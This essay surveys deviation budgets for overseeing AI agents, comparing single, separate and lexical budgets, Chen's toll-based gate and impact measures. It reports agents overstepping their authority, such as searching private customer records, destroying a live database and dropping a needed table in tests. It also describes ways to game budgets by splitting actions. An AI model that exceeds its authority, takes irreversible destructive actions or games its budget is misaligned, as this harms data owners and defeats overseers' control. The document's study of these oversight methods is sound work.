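# Measuring Unlike Deviations from a Plan in One Common Budget

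## What a deviation budget counts and why the adding is hard

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. For longer tasks, the people responsible for the agent often approve a plan before the work starts. A deviation is any departure from that plan, such as using extra resources, skipping a step, causing an unplanned side effect or changing the goal. A deviation budget limits the total deviation over a task, and each deviation uses up part of it. Adding deviations is hard because machine time, skipped checks, lost data and altered goals have no common unit, so anyone who wants a total must first decide how to add them.

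### Why cap the total

Steps that are each tolerable can add up to a result nobody approved, so overseers can't rely on checking each action on its own. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a safety detector for long agent runs, cites evidence that individually safe steps can become threatening in a particular sequence, and that detectors checking one turn at a time routinely miss this. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), describes how an early mistake grows. It alters the files, notes and context the agent uses for its next decision, so later decisions build on the mistake.

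Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted but laborious route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. None involved an attacker. In one illustration, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to make the draft richer. Among the models that completed at least 90% of the tasks, between 43% and 61% of runs exceeded the agent's authority. Yet for 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without doing so, which means the tasks seldom required it. Because the tasks were designed to tempt agents, these rates do not estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

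Cao and colleagues mark each action 0 or 1 and count a run as drifting if the sum exceeds zero. This is in effect a deviation budget of zero, which makes sense for a line the agent should never cross. But long tasks rarely go exactly as planned, and a zero budget would halt most of them over a slow network or a renamed file. A limit above zero would allow for such deviations, but it raises the problem of how to add different kinds together.

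### The database example

In an invented case, an agent has an approved plan to move a company's customer database to a new server. The agent uses 14 machine-hours instead of the planned 10, skips the test of whether the backup can be restored, deletes 12,000 old records that have no copy, and narrows the goal from "move every customer" to "move customers active in the last two years".

A busy engineer might approve most of these deviations one at a time because the server was slow, the backup has always worked, the old records were clutter, or inactive customers can wait. Together, the deviations leave the company with an incomplete database, an untested backup, and permanently missing records.

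Accidents of this type have happened. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss in television.

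### Four deviations, four kinds of quantity

The usual vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales into four types (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio) according to how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the resulting rule that one should use only statistics that still hold after a switch between equally legitimate versions of a scale, such as inches and centimetres.

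Machine-hours can be added because they form a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal units. An overrun of 4 hours plus an overrun of 3 makes 7, and 14 hours is 1.4 times 10 hours, a ratio that stays the same in minutes.

The skipped test is a yes-or-no fact. Its codes are only labels, which Stevens calls a nominal scale, so the arithmetic available is counting cases. "Two skipped steps" is a valid count, but it gives skipping the restore test the same weight as skipping a courtesy email.

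The number of records deleted is a misleading measure of the deletion, because the overseers care how bad the loss is. Losing 12,000 unpaid invoices is worse than losing 12,000 duplicate log entries. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same point with the example of a chemical plant. An AI system penalized for the mass of its waste has a reason to pick the reaction that produces the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic.

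Severity is therefore usually measured in ordered grades, an ordinal scale. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade agents' actions by how far someone can undo them, in five classes from R0 to R4. Suppose an overseer numbers the classes 0 to 4 and adds the numbers up. Three R2 actions then total 6 and outweigh one R4 action, which counts as 4. If the overseer changes R4's number to 10, the classes stay in the same order, but the R4 action now outweighs the same three R2 actions. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this problem by classing each action by its highest applicable effect, since finding a maximum requires only the order.

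Their scheme also shows that grading is unreliable. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the existing register and 67 were higher. They do not treat this as an accuracy estimate. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change. They add that reversibility cannot substitute for severity, since an action that someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm.

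None of these scales fits the narrowed goal, because narrowing the goal changes the standard for success. Every customer left behind is a failure under the original goal, but under the new one the agent has finished the job, and deleting the 12,000 records looks like routine cleanup if they belonged to inactive customers. An overseer should count the customers left out, but that count measures only the shortfall and misses that the agent has begun to decide what finishing means. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a test set of agent failures that involve no attacker, separates goal faults from procedural ones. Booking a hotel for a user who only wanted a comparison breaks a goal constraint, while sending an authorized payment without confirming the recipient breaks a procedural one. Annotators check for each fault in a fixed order, which is explicitly not a ranking of severity.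 The scheme therefore distinguishes a skipped test from a changed goal but gives no rate for converting one into the other.

Stevens's rule should not be treated as a prohibition. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, but warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of Stevens's typology ignore both the classical criticisms of it and later developments in data analysis.

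According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science*, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that one can sometimes build additive scales for two attributes just by observing how their combinations rank. In the database case, overseers would rank whole bundles, such as "four extra hours and a skipped test" against "no extra hours and a small deletion". If the rankings were regular enough, overseers could derive the points from them. One of the required regularities is that different amounts of extra hours must rank in the same order whether or not the agent skipped the test, which is a demanding condition but one that overseers could check. Unlike deviations can therefore be added in principle, but only if the rankings are shown to meet such conditions.

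### Baseline and exchange rate

Before pricing a deviation, the overseers have to say what it deviates from. The baseline is the course of events against which they measure it. Lindner and colleagues, who write about agents that learn from numerical rewards, split the penalty for side effects into three parts:

reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures the distance from the baseline and λ sets how much that distance counts against the task. Much of the research they review uses "the agent does nothing" as the baseline. They object that doing nothing is not always safe, because an agent that did nothing while driving on a highway would crash.

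In the database migration, the choice of baseline changes nearly every entry. Compared with the approved plan, the agent used 4 extra hours, skipped one test and failed to move some customers. Compared with doing nothing, it used 14 hours, and each customer it correctly moved counts as an impact. The skipped test and the unmoved customers no longer count, because without a migration nobody would have run the test or moved the customers. Only the 12,000 deleted records count the same under both baselines. A budget for deviations from a plan therefore needs the plan as its baseline, in the version people approved rather than the agent's later edit.

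A third option is to compare each action with a safe substitute. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) assigns each action a toll, which is the amount it takes from the budget. It compares deleting a database table with logging the proposed deletion without executing it. The contract fixes these substitutes in advance so the operator cannot pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

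An exchange rate, or weight, is how much of one kind of deviation counts as equal to one unit of another. Lindner and colleagues note that λ must in general also perform a "unit-conversion" to make the penalty comparable with the reward. Any single total contains such rates, even if nobody wrote them down. If an extra machine-hour counts as 1 point and deleting the records counts as 50, the company is treating 240 lost records as equal to one hour of computing. Many managers would want to reconsider if they saw that rate written out. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes a formula that weighs money, expected failure losses and human attention against the value of the work, and describes the weights as organizational policy rather than universal constants.

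### Three tallies

Three positions on the adding problem follow. All the numbers here are invented, and the separate limits use the same points as the single budget only to make them easier to compare.

| Deviation | Kind of quantity | Charge in points | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 extra machine-hours | ratio scale | 4 | 25 |
| Skipped restore test | yes-or-no fact | 15 | 25 |
| 12,000 records deleted, no copy | ordered severity | 50 | 40 |
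| Narrowed goal | change of yardstick | 20 | 25 |
| Total | | 89 | |

**A single budget** converts all deviations to a common unit and limits their sum, which the technical literature calls "scalarized". With a limit of 100, the total of 89 leaves 11 points, so the agent continues. If the deletion counted as 62 points instead of 50, the total would be 101 and the agent would stop. At 61 points, it would still continue. Whether the migration continues therefore depends on whether lost records count as 61 points or 62, and no ordinal scale can supply that precision.

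The order of the deviations also matters. A gate is a check before an action that lets it through, replaces it with a safer one or sends it to a person. Suppose the deviations arrive in the order of the table, with the deletion charged at 62. The running total goes 4, 19, 81 and passes the limit of 100 only when the agent narrows the goal, so the gate stops the agent after the records are gone. If the agent had narrowed the goal before the deletion, the deletion would have taken the total past 100, and the gate would have stopped it under the same charges and limit.

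The optional ledger in *CASEL* (2026) is a current example of a single budget. It adds up estimates of expected harm and blocks any action that would take the total over the limit. Its guarantee holds only if no estimate is lower than the true expected harm.

**Separate budgets** set one limit for each kind of deviation, with no trading between them. The 50-point deletion exceeds its limit of 40, and the 21 points that the agent left unused on machine-hours cannot offset the excess. Raising the charge to 62 does not change this result. The limits also don't need a common unit. The overseers could write "at most 25 extra hours" and "no deletion above class R2", and the second of these uses only the order of the grades. However, an agent that stays exactly at all four limits accumulates 115 points, more than the single budget allows, without triggering an alarm. *Concordat* (2026), a system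 for coordinating agents, uses separate budgets for resources. It tracks tokens (the units of text a model processes), tool calls and dollars separately, and a run stops once any limited amount reaches zero.

**Lexical priority** is a ranking in which any difference on the first criterion outweighs all differences on the later ones. Here the first criterion is avoiding irreversible effects, meaning changes that neither the agent nor its overseers can later undo within stated time and cost limits. The gate blocks the deletion before any points are added, and no saving in machine-hours can justify it. The agent must copy the records first or leave them alone. The next rule then applies to the other three deviations, which total 39 points.

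This position avoids assigning the deletion a budget value, but it requires a line between reversible and irreversible actions. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state, an agent that can already restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The deletion doesn't qualify because there is no full record. Other cases are less clear because undoing an action often has a cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that can freely put an item in a cart but may need human approval to place an order, because reversing the order means an expensive return. Setting the cost limit in the definition therefore also requires judgment.

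Working systems also combine these positions. *POLAR* (2026), which searches for a way to reverse an agent's planned actions, returns both a hard gate and a figure for cumulative loss, which is close to lexical priority followed by a sum. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) weights risk and cost when choosing an action, and also sets a ceiling on risk and a budget for cumulative cost.

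### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

A single budget depends entirely on the exchange rates between deviations, as the step from 61 to 62 shows, and it is unclear whether anyone can justify them. Separate budgets need exchange rates only within each kind of deviation.

Giving a change of goal 20 points, as the table does, assumes that it can be counted on the same scale as other deviations. If a changed goal alters how the agent and its overseers value everything else, it may belong outside the budget and require a person's approval instead.

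Adding the charges for the skipped test and the deletion may understate their combined seriousness. The table sets each charge as if neither deviation affected the other, but an agent that has stopped checking its backups is less trustworthy with deletions, so the pair may deserve more than 65 points.

It is unclear how the rules should treat small chances of irreversible harm. Suppose the deletion had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being permanent. A single budget that multiplies harm by probability would add a negligible 0.05 points. Lexical priority, taken literally, would still rule out the deletion, along with nearly every other command an agent could run on a live database.

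## One budget priced by expected loss

In the database example, the result under a single budget depended on whether the deleted records counted as 61 points or 62, and nobody had justified either figure. Supporters of a single budget start from the claim that overseers who choose consistently already hold such figures implicitly, and that the right questions can bring them out. They can add that one budget gets more work done for the same harm and leaves only one balance to watch. Hao-Hsuan Chen, who works on risk management and insurance at National Chengchi University, set out the toll scheme mentioned earlier, the most developed version for AI agents, in two papers in May 2026.

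### From consistent choices to one number

The claim about consistent choices rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns gambles, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate its four axioms, which in words are:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the overseers prefer one or are indifferent between them.
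- Transitivity: if they rank a first gamble at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, they rank the first at least as high as the third.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two they prefer.
- Continuity: if one gamble ranks between two others, some probability mix of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

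Overseers who satisfy all four axioms rank gambles as if they had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and compared the gambles' probability-weighted average utilities. Conversely, overseers who rank gambles this way satisfy all four axioms. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The continuity axiom allows a single number to measure how bad each deviation is. In the database migration, suppose the best outcome is a run that follows the plan exactly and the worst is the loss of the whole database. Losing the 12,000 old records falls between them. By continuity, some chance of losing the whole database is exactly as bad, for these overseers, as losing the old records for certain. If they settle on 5%, the deletion scores 5 on a scale of badness from 0 to 100. If they treat the four extra machine-hours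 as equal to a 0.01% chance of losing everything, the overrun scores 0.01. The deletion then counts as 500 times the overrun, compared with 12.5 times under the invented points in the first tally. Without continuity, there might be no such chance, and the ranking could need an ordered list of numbers, as lexical priority does.

This partly answers the objection from measurement scales. The overseers only rank gambles, but the probabilities in those gambles provide the equal steps that severity grades lack.

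Completeness is the axiom that philosophers most readily give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require a judgment on every pair of options. Most decision theorists ask only that someone could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. By that standard, an engineer is not irrational for having no view on whether losing old invoices is worse than a week's delay. But a gate must either allow the deletion or block it, so whoever configures it has to fill the gap.

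The theorem also doesn't justify adding scores together or setting a ceiling on the total, so a budget needs a separate argument for each. Its numbers apply to whole outcomes, so the score for "skipped test and deletion" need not equal the sum of the two separate scores. And it only describes how to choose the best gamble.

### More work for the same harm

A single budget can allow more work than separate limits for the same total expected loss. Suppose a company limits the expected loss from its agents' refunds to $1,000 a week, and the expected loss from their file changes to another $1,000. At those limits, allowing one more dollar of expected loss would let the agents complete another $2 worth of work on refunds or $10 worth on file changes. These values are the limits' shadow prices, the value gained by loosening each limit by one unit. If the company moves $100 of allowance from refunds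 to file changes, it gives up about $200 of work and gains about $1,000, while the total expected loss stays at $2,000. It can keep gaining by moving allowance until the shadow prices are equal. A single budget permits these moves without anyone revising the limits.

Public spending on safety shows how much such rates can differ when nobody compares them. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, and the median measure for controlling toxins cost $2.8 million, about 147 times as much. The US think tank NCPA lists, for example, heart transplants at $158,000 per year of life and school-bus seat belts at $2.8 million. Researchers who examined 185 such programs concluded that the same money, spent on the cheaper measures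 first, could have saved about twice as many years of life. This comparison requires accepting years of life as the common unit, which is easier to defend for these programs than any unit yet proposed for an agent's deviations.

The nearest evidence for agents comes from a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), in which a fleet of purchasing agents draws on one shared balance. A ledger charges each transaction a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. On a mixture of refundable and final transactions, this ledger let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the kinds of transaction became more alike, which fits the argument, since there is little to gain from trading one transaction for another when both carry the same charge.

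However, both arms of that comparison pooled everything under one limit, so the result supports accurate charges more than it supports one budget over several. Pooling also has a practical weakness that the arithmetic above doesn't show. A gate usually approves actions one at a time in order of arrival, so an agent can use up the shared budget on trivial work before the valuable work comes up.

### One balance to watch

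Mohammadi's main scenario shows the danger of checking actions only one at a time. Fifty agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a day. A supplier's price alert then gives every agent a reason to buy at once. With limits on individual orders only, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and reached 2.4 times that level on average. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the tolerance. When the agents had to draw on one shared balance before each purchase, the fleet stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs.

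The timing of the charge also matters. A circuit breaker that halted the fleet once observed losses reached the limit let losses climb to 2.2 times the tolerance when its information lagged by 50 time steps, because the purchases had already gone through. The shared balance, however, admitted only 14% of the purchases in the sudden burst, and later work had to wait until the budget refilled.

Separate budgets can also stop an agent, but they don't give a total for the harm it may still cause. An overseer would want that total when deciding whether to let a task continue overnight.

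### Chen's toll

Chen applies the charge to actions with side effects, such as payments, database writes, emails and code deployments, but not to internal reasoning. An action qualifies if it changes something outside the agent that the contract lists, and if the agent cannot reverse the change on its own within set limits of time and cost.

The toll on an action is the risk of taking it minus the risk of taking its safe default:

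toll(a) = ρ(loss if the agent does a) − ρ(loss if the agent does the safe default)

Here ρ is a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. The safe default is the substitute action that the contract fixes in advance. It must be the action that commits the agent to the least while preserving the same intent, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Both losses include all later losses if the agent continues under the same policy.

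A negative toll counts as zero, so it neither uses up the agent's budget nor adds to it. An agent therefore cannot offset the toll on a deletion by closing a security hole. It can still lower that toll by taking precautions, such as copying the old records first, which reduces the loss from deleting the originals.

The simplest choice for ρ is the expected loss. With a 2% chance of losing 10,000 and a safe default that risks nothing, the toll would be 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. Chen uses a more cautious formula as the reference, the entropic risk measure:

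ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)]

E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ sets how much extra weight large losses get. With γ = 0.0003, a loss of 10,000 gives exp(3), or about 20.09, and no loss gives 1. The average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20.09 ≈ 1.382. Its natural logarithm is about 0.3233, and dividing by 0.0003 gives a toll of about 1,078, more than five times the expected loss. If the safe default carried a certain loss of 50, say from a delay, the toll would drop to 1,028.

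This extra caution is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the entropic figure is the certain loss that someone with an exponential utility function would find as bad as the gamble. The figure also grows more than proportionally with the size of the loss. For a 2% chance of losing 20,000 it is about 7,342, nearly seven times the figure for a 2% chance of losing half as much.

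The value of γ is a policy choice, and the toll is very sensitive to it. For a 2% chance of losing 10,000, γ = 0.0001 gives a toll of about 338 and γ = 0.001 gives about 6,090. Two companies that agree on every probability and loss could still charge tolls that differ by a factor of 18.

One reason to accept the complication is that it keeps risk rankings consistent over time. If the measure ranks one future loss as no riskier than another at a later step, whatever happens in between, it must rank them the same way now. Chen notes that a common alternative, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, can fail this requirement when recalculated at every step.

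### The budget update and its guarantee

Nobody can calculate the exact toll for every action during a task, so the gate works with an upper estimate, c̄. It lets the action through only if the estimate fits the remaining budget B, and then subtracts it:

if c̄ ≤ B, execute the action and set B to B − c̄

The gate blocks an action if its estimated toll exceeds the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 3,000 and the gate estimates an action's toll at 1,200 when the true toll is 1,078. Two such actions leave 600, so the gate blocks a third. By then it has deducted 2,400, although the true tolls total only 2,156.

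With probability at least 1 − δ, the true tolls of all executed actions add up to no more than the starting budget. The gate keeps the sum of the estimated tolls within that budget, so if every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the sum of the true tolls is within it too.

That condition is the hard part to meet. Chen assumes that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimates are high enough simultaneously for every action the gate evaluates. Conformal prediction, a standard way to obtain such estimates, sets error margins from past cases. The basic method requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the old ones. An agent that adjusts its behavior to the tolls generally violates this requirement, and Chen leaves the general problem open.

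The guarantee limits the total risk charge, not the loss. An agent charged 1,200 for the action above still has a 2% chance of losing 10,000. The second paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), comes closer to limiting losses. It requires each action to have a reserve, an amount set aside to cover the added loss from that action except for a small permitted chance of error. The permitted errors over the whole task must stay below a set total. In the same example, a permitted error of 5% would allow a reserve of zero, because the loss happens only 2% of the time, while a permitted error of 1% would require the full 10,000. If a company spread a total allowance of 5% evenly over 50 actions, each would get 0.1%, so an action like this one would need the full 10,000 in reserve.

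Chen also does not claim that tolls improve outcomes overall. An agent with no safer substitute may stop working, and a toll on one action may push the agent toward worse results elsewhere.

### Why splitting an action saves nothing

Charging for each action separately gives an agent, or the company running it, a reason to split a large action into smaller ones with a lower total charge. Chen prevents this by charging for the increase in a running total called exposure, written E. Exposure covers everything inside a boundary the contract defines, such as one company's payments in one currency over one week. A function Φ, which starts at zero and never decreases, converts exposure into a total charge. The toll on an action that raises exposure from E₀ to E₁ is Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀).

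Over a sequence of T actions, the tolls add up to

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(E_T) − Φ(E_{T−1})] = Φ(E_T) − Φ(E₀)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last terms. The total depends only on where exposure starts and ends, regardless of the number of steps.

If Φ(E) = E², one step of 10 uses 100 units of the budget. Ten steps of 1 use 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 units, which also add up to 100. If the gate reset the running total to zero after each step, each step would use 1 unit and all ten would use only 10.

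The result requires that the risk inside the boundary depend on total exposure and on outside conditions that splitting cannot reset. If the order of the actions changes the risk, reordering them could still lower the charge. The result also applies only within one boundary. With the same function, two accounts with an exposure of 5 each would be charged 25 + 25 = 50, while a single account with an exposure of 10 would be charged 100. A follow-up from June, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), prevents this by charging for the combined exposure of all accounts under common control. That works only if the insurer can tell which accounts belong together.

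In a test in Chen's second May paper, a single $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, which a budget of 500 could not cover, while ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500 with no reserve because each was small enough to count as routine. Chen fixed this by adding up the payouts and charging 1.5 for every dollar above the first 50, which gives 1.5 × 450 = 675 in both cases. But an agent handing out coupons one at a time could still issue seven of them, worth $350, before the budget ran out. Chen therefore added a second rule, under which the gate prices the whole bundle before releasing any part, so that an agent cannot complete part of an action that the gate would have refused as a whole.

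### The price of an irreversible action

Chen also proves that an irreversible action always carries a positive price, which the paper calls the irreversible-authority premium, if three conditions hold in at least one of the models of the world that the contract treats as plausible. First, the action never leads to a smaller loss than its safe default, and there is a positive probability that its loss is larger by at least a set amount. Second, no later action can completely eliminate the extra loss. Third, the extra loss increases the measured risk. The premium is the largest gap in risk between the action and its default across all the plausible models.

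In a separate result, adding an irreversible action to the set an agent is permitted to take raises the reserve needed for the whole set only if the action's worst-case risk exceeds that of everything the agent may already do. For example, an agent that may already erase the entire database doesn't need a larger reserve when it is also permitted to erase one table, although each use of that permission still uses some of the budget.

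The theorem shows that the premium is above zero, but not how large it is. It also assumes that the premium is finite, so a large enough budget can allow any irreversible action it covers. Someone who believes in lexical priority would reject that assumption.

### Seven classes of action

Chen sorts actions into seven classes to compare tolls across different kinds of work. The gate classifies each action by the effects recorded in the tool's specification, regardless of how the agent describes it.

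| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | list the tables in a database | the action itself |
| Additive write | insert a row | the action itself |
| Small payment | issue a coupon below the cap | the action itself |
| Modifying write | update a row | record the change without applying it |
| Destructive | drop a table | log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | issue a refund above the cap | draft it for human approval |
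| External commitment | email a customer | hand the request to a person |

Actions in the first three classes go ahead with no toll. The cap between small and large payments is fixed, so giving an agent a bigger budget does not reclassify its large refunds as small. If an action fits several classes and one of them is external commitment, it counts as an external commitment. For example, a bank transfer that also notifies a vendor counts as a commitment to the vendor.

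Chen justifies that order by saying that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget". Chen thereby concedes a large limitation of the pricing scheme, but the experiments still assign reserves to external commitments and release those commitments once the budget is high enough. If the statement is right, the gate should send every such action to a person regardless of the balance.

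The scheme also covers less than a full deviation budget would. Of the four deviations in the database migration, only the deletion clearly has a toll. Skipping the restore test is not an action, so the gate sets no toll for it, although a good loss estimate would raise the toll on the deletion because nobody had checked the backup. The agent also incurs no toll for customers it never moves. Reading data draws on a separate privacy budget, so even this design does not use a single budget for everything.

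### What happened in the tests

Chen tested the gate in four environments. The database environment used 360 recorded runs, 30 for each combination of three language models and four scenarios. Chen replayed each run under different budgets, so that differences in the results came from the gate rather than chance variation in the models. The refund environment was a simulator with five customer-service cases. The other two replayed 30 runs each from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents.

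The main measure is the reserve needed before the gate releases a given share of the agent's authority. Authority here means the actions the agent proposes, and riskier classes of action are weighted more heavily in the refund and τ-bench environments.

| Environment | Reserve for 50% release | For 75% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund simulator | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| τ-bench retail | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
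| τ-bench airline | 1,014 | 2,150 | not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | not reached | not reached |

The highest figure for 50% release is 22 times the lowest, so a balance of 1,000 would give the refund agent full authority and the database agent none. The more plausible database figure is 6,457. One passage in the paper places it above the tested range, which ended at 8,000, but also reports 55% release at 8,000. Chen interprets the order of the environments as a sign of how hard their worst actions are to reverse.

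The database results also show that a small increase in a single budget can sharply raise losses. Up to a budget of 5,500, the gate admitted no priced action and no loss occurred. Between 5,750 and 6,250, it admitted some changes to data, and average losses were roughly $150 to $230. At 6,500, the budget was large enough to cover dropping a table. That destructive action went through in 53% of runs, and the average loss jumped to $947, about 88% of the loss with no gate. The airline runs had a similar jump between budgets of 500 and 750, where the budget became large enough to cover bookings and the paper's estimate of losses rose from 25 to 356.

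The refund simulator gives the best support for pricing. A fixed cap on each action released 75% of the agent's authority, with an average loss of $287. The priced budget, set at 700, released 77% with an average loss of $147. The simulator also counted the cost of wrongly refusing customers, so the gate could not score well by blocking everything. But the comparison used only five cases, so a different selection could change the result.

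Chen then ran a live test in which GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini worked on a real Postgres database that they could change only through the gate. In one task the models had to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and in the other they had to clean up old rows. Chen repeated each combination of model, task and budget setting five times. With a budget of 500, which was too small for any of the harmful actions, the gate prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs, $1,350 per run in the first task and $700 per run in the second. This shows that the gate reliably refuses actions that exceed the budget, but not whether it can distinguish a good deletion from a bad one.

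With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models dropped the needed table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. The models also differed in how often they tried again after a refusal, and their ranking reversed between the two tasks. The protection a given budget provides therefore depends on the agent as well as on the price list.

### Where the loss figures come from

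Every toll depends on an estimate of the loss an action might cause, and in these tests Chen supplied the losses. The $1,350 loss for wrongly dropping the table comes from the contract's loss model, and the gate reserved about 6,359 for that action, nearly five times the loss. The refund losses are also synthetic. Chen therefore presents the ranking of the four environments as valid only for the cases tested, not as an estimate for whole industries.

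Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that AI agents have no history of settled claims yet. They instead estimate losses with written rules that combine what the agent did with what the customer stood to lose. Experts reviewed 300 of the labels these rules produced and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but can't confirm the loss amounts. Predicting which runs will go wrong is harder. On 5,000 recorded coding runs, the paper's risk score reached 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a trained neural network reached only 0.676.

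Charges that are too low are harder to notice than charges that are too high. When Mohammadi set the charges at half their correct level, the fleet exceeded its true risk limit in 32% of runs while the ledger showed nothing wrong. When the charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed value went through, which operators would notice at once. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side, and adds that data exposure, outages and damage to reputation may need their own budgets because, unlike money, they are hard to convert into a common unit.

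## One budget measured in lost options: AI impact measures

Impact measures are formulas for how much an agent changes its surroundings. Research on them offers a common unit that needs neither Chen's loss figures nor a price list. The unit is how much an action changes what an agent could still achieve. Wasted fuel, a broken machine and a seized server all change that, so in principle one total can cover them.

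### Attainable utility and the unit of impact

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Oregon State University, proposed a complete budget of this kind in 2018 and called the method attainable utility preservation. In this scheme, a goal is any rule that scores outcomes from 0 to 1. A goal's attainable utility is the best expected score the agent could reach from its present position. It differs from the current score as what a person could earn in a year differs from their bank balance.

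The penalty for an action is the total change in attainable utility across many goals, compared with doing nothing:

penalty(a) = Σ w × |attainable utility after a − attainable utility after doing nothing|

The sum runs over the goals, w is the weight of each goal, and the bars mean that increases count as well as decreases. Turner's theoretical version includes every goal that a computer could evaluate and gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. The designers don't have to work out which goals people care about, because Turner assumes that an action that ruins those goals will usually ruin many others too.

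A penalty of 0.3 means little by itself, so Turner compares it with a reference action. The agent has a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the penalty for making one paperclip is the unit of impact. The designers allow the agent N units, and the agent picks the plan with the highest modified score:

modified score = task score − Σ penalty / (N × unit of impact)

The task score cannot exceed 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, so a plan with more than N units of impact is never worth starting. Past penalties also count against any further action until the end of a long period, such as 100 years. Otherwise an agent whose attempts kept failing could keep trying forever, since each new plan would seem to fall within the limit.

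Unlike Chen's gate, Turner's budget is part of what the agent tries to maximize, so it holds only if the agent chooses by the modified score and predicts the effects of its actions well.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot has to cross a small grid to an exit. A crate blocks the direct route, but there is a longer way round. The overseers measure impact using three other goals, weighted equally: having the crate in the center of the room, standing on the far square, and keeping a lamp lit. The table shows how well the robot could still do on each goal after each option, with each option counted as one action.

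| Action | Crate in center | Far square | Lamp lit | Penalty | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one paperclip | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Take the long way, draining the battery | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Pick up a spare battery | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 45 |
| Push the crate into a corner for good | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 90 |

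Draining the battery counts against the budget because it leaves the robot less charge for anything else. The corner counts for more because it closes off one goal completely. The spare battery also counts because it makes the robot more capable, even though it harms nothing.

Suppose the budget is 100 units and reaching the exit scores 0.8 by either route. Pushing the crate gives 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The long way gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the robot takes it. Without the long way, the robot would push the crate only if the budget were above 112.5 units.

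Later actions cannot reduce the total, because it is a sum of absolute values. If the robot picks up the spare battery and then puts it back, its abilities return to where they began, but each step changed them by 0.45 compared with doing nothing at that moment, so the robot uses 90 units of its budget in all. Splitting an action into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total either, because the changes along the way add up to at least the overall change. They can add up to more, so how much the agent can do with N units depends on how finely the designers divide its actions.

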